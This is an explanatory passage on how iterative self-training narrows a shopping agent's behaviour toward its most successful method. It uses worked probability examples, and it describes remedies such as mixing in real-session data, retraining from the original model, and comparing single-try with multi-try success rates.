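Variety can also disappear during training, especially when a developer trains each version of an agent on the previous version's attempts. Suppose an agent finds products by searching in 90% of its attempts and by browsing categories in 10%. Searching leads to a successful purchase 80% of the time, and browsing 40%. If the developer keeps only the successful attempts, about 95% of them will use search.

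A new version that imitates these attempts will browse only about 5% of the time. The odds of searching rather than browsing double every round, from 9 to 1 at the start to 18 to 1 after one round and 288 to 1 after five. The agent now succeeds more often in the practice shop but has almost stopped browsing, which it will need to do in a real shop with a poor search function.

Rare behaviour can also disappear by chance, even if it works just as well. If a developer trains the next version on 200 recorded attempts, a method the agent uses in 1% of its attempts has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of not appearing in any of them, which leaves the next version with no example to imitate.

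Verification keeps failed attempts out of the training data, where the next version would copy their mistakes and add its own. But it can't bring back a method that no longer appears. In the example above, it speeds up the narrowing because it removes a larger share of the browsing attempts than of the searching attempts.

Fresh data from real use can keep rare methods from disappearing. Suppose 10% of the examples in each round come from real shopping sessions, in which people browse 10% of the time. The agent's share of browsing then settles at about 1.8% instead of falling towards zero. RL can raise this small share if the agent trains in a shop where browsing works better. Real sessions also contain things that a generator seldom produces, such as duplicate customer records and orders that went through despite an error message.

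Developers can slow the loss in other ways. CUA-Master retrained the original model in each round on all the data collected so far, instead of continuing from the previous round's model. Chang and colleagues took their SFT data from 17 public datasets containing the work of many models, which makes it less likely that one model's habits dominate.

A developer can notice the problem early by comparing how often the agent succeeds on a single try with how often it succeeds at least once in several tries. In Chang and colleagues' RL on programming problems, the single-try rate rose from 68.6% to 75.9%, and the rate for at least one success in eight tries rose from 85.1% to 87.4%. The model mainly became more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. If the single-try rate kept rising while the eight-try rate fell, the agent would probably be losing methods some of the problems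 require.
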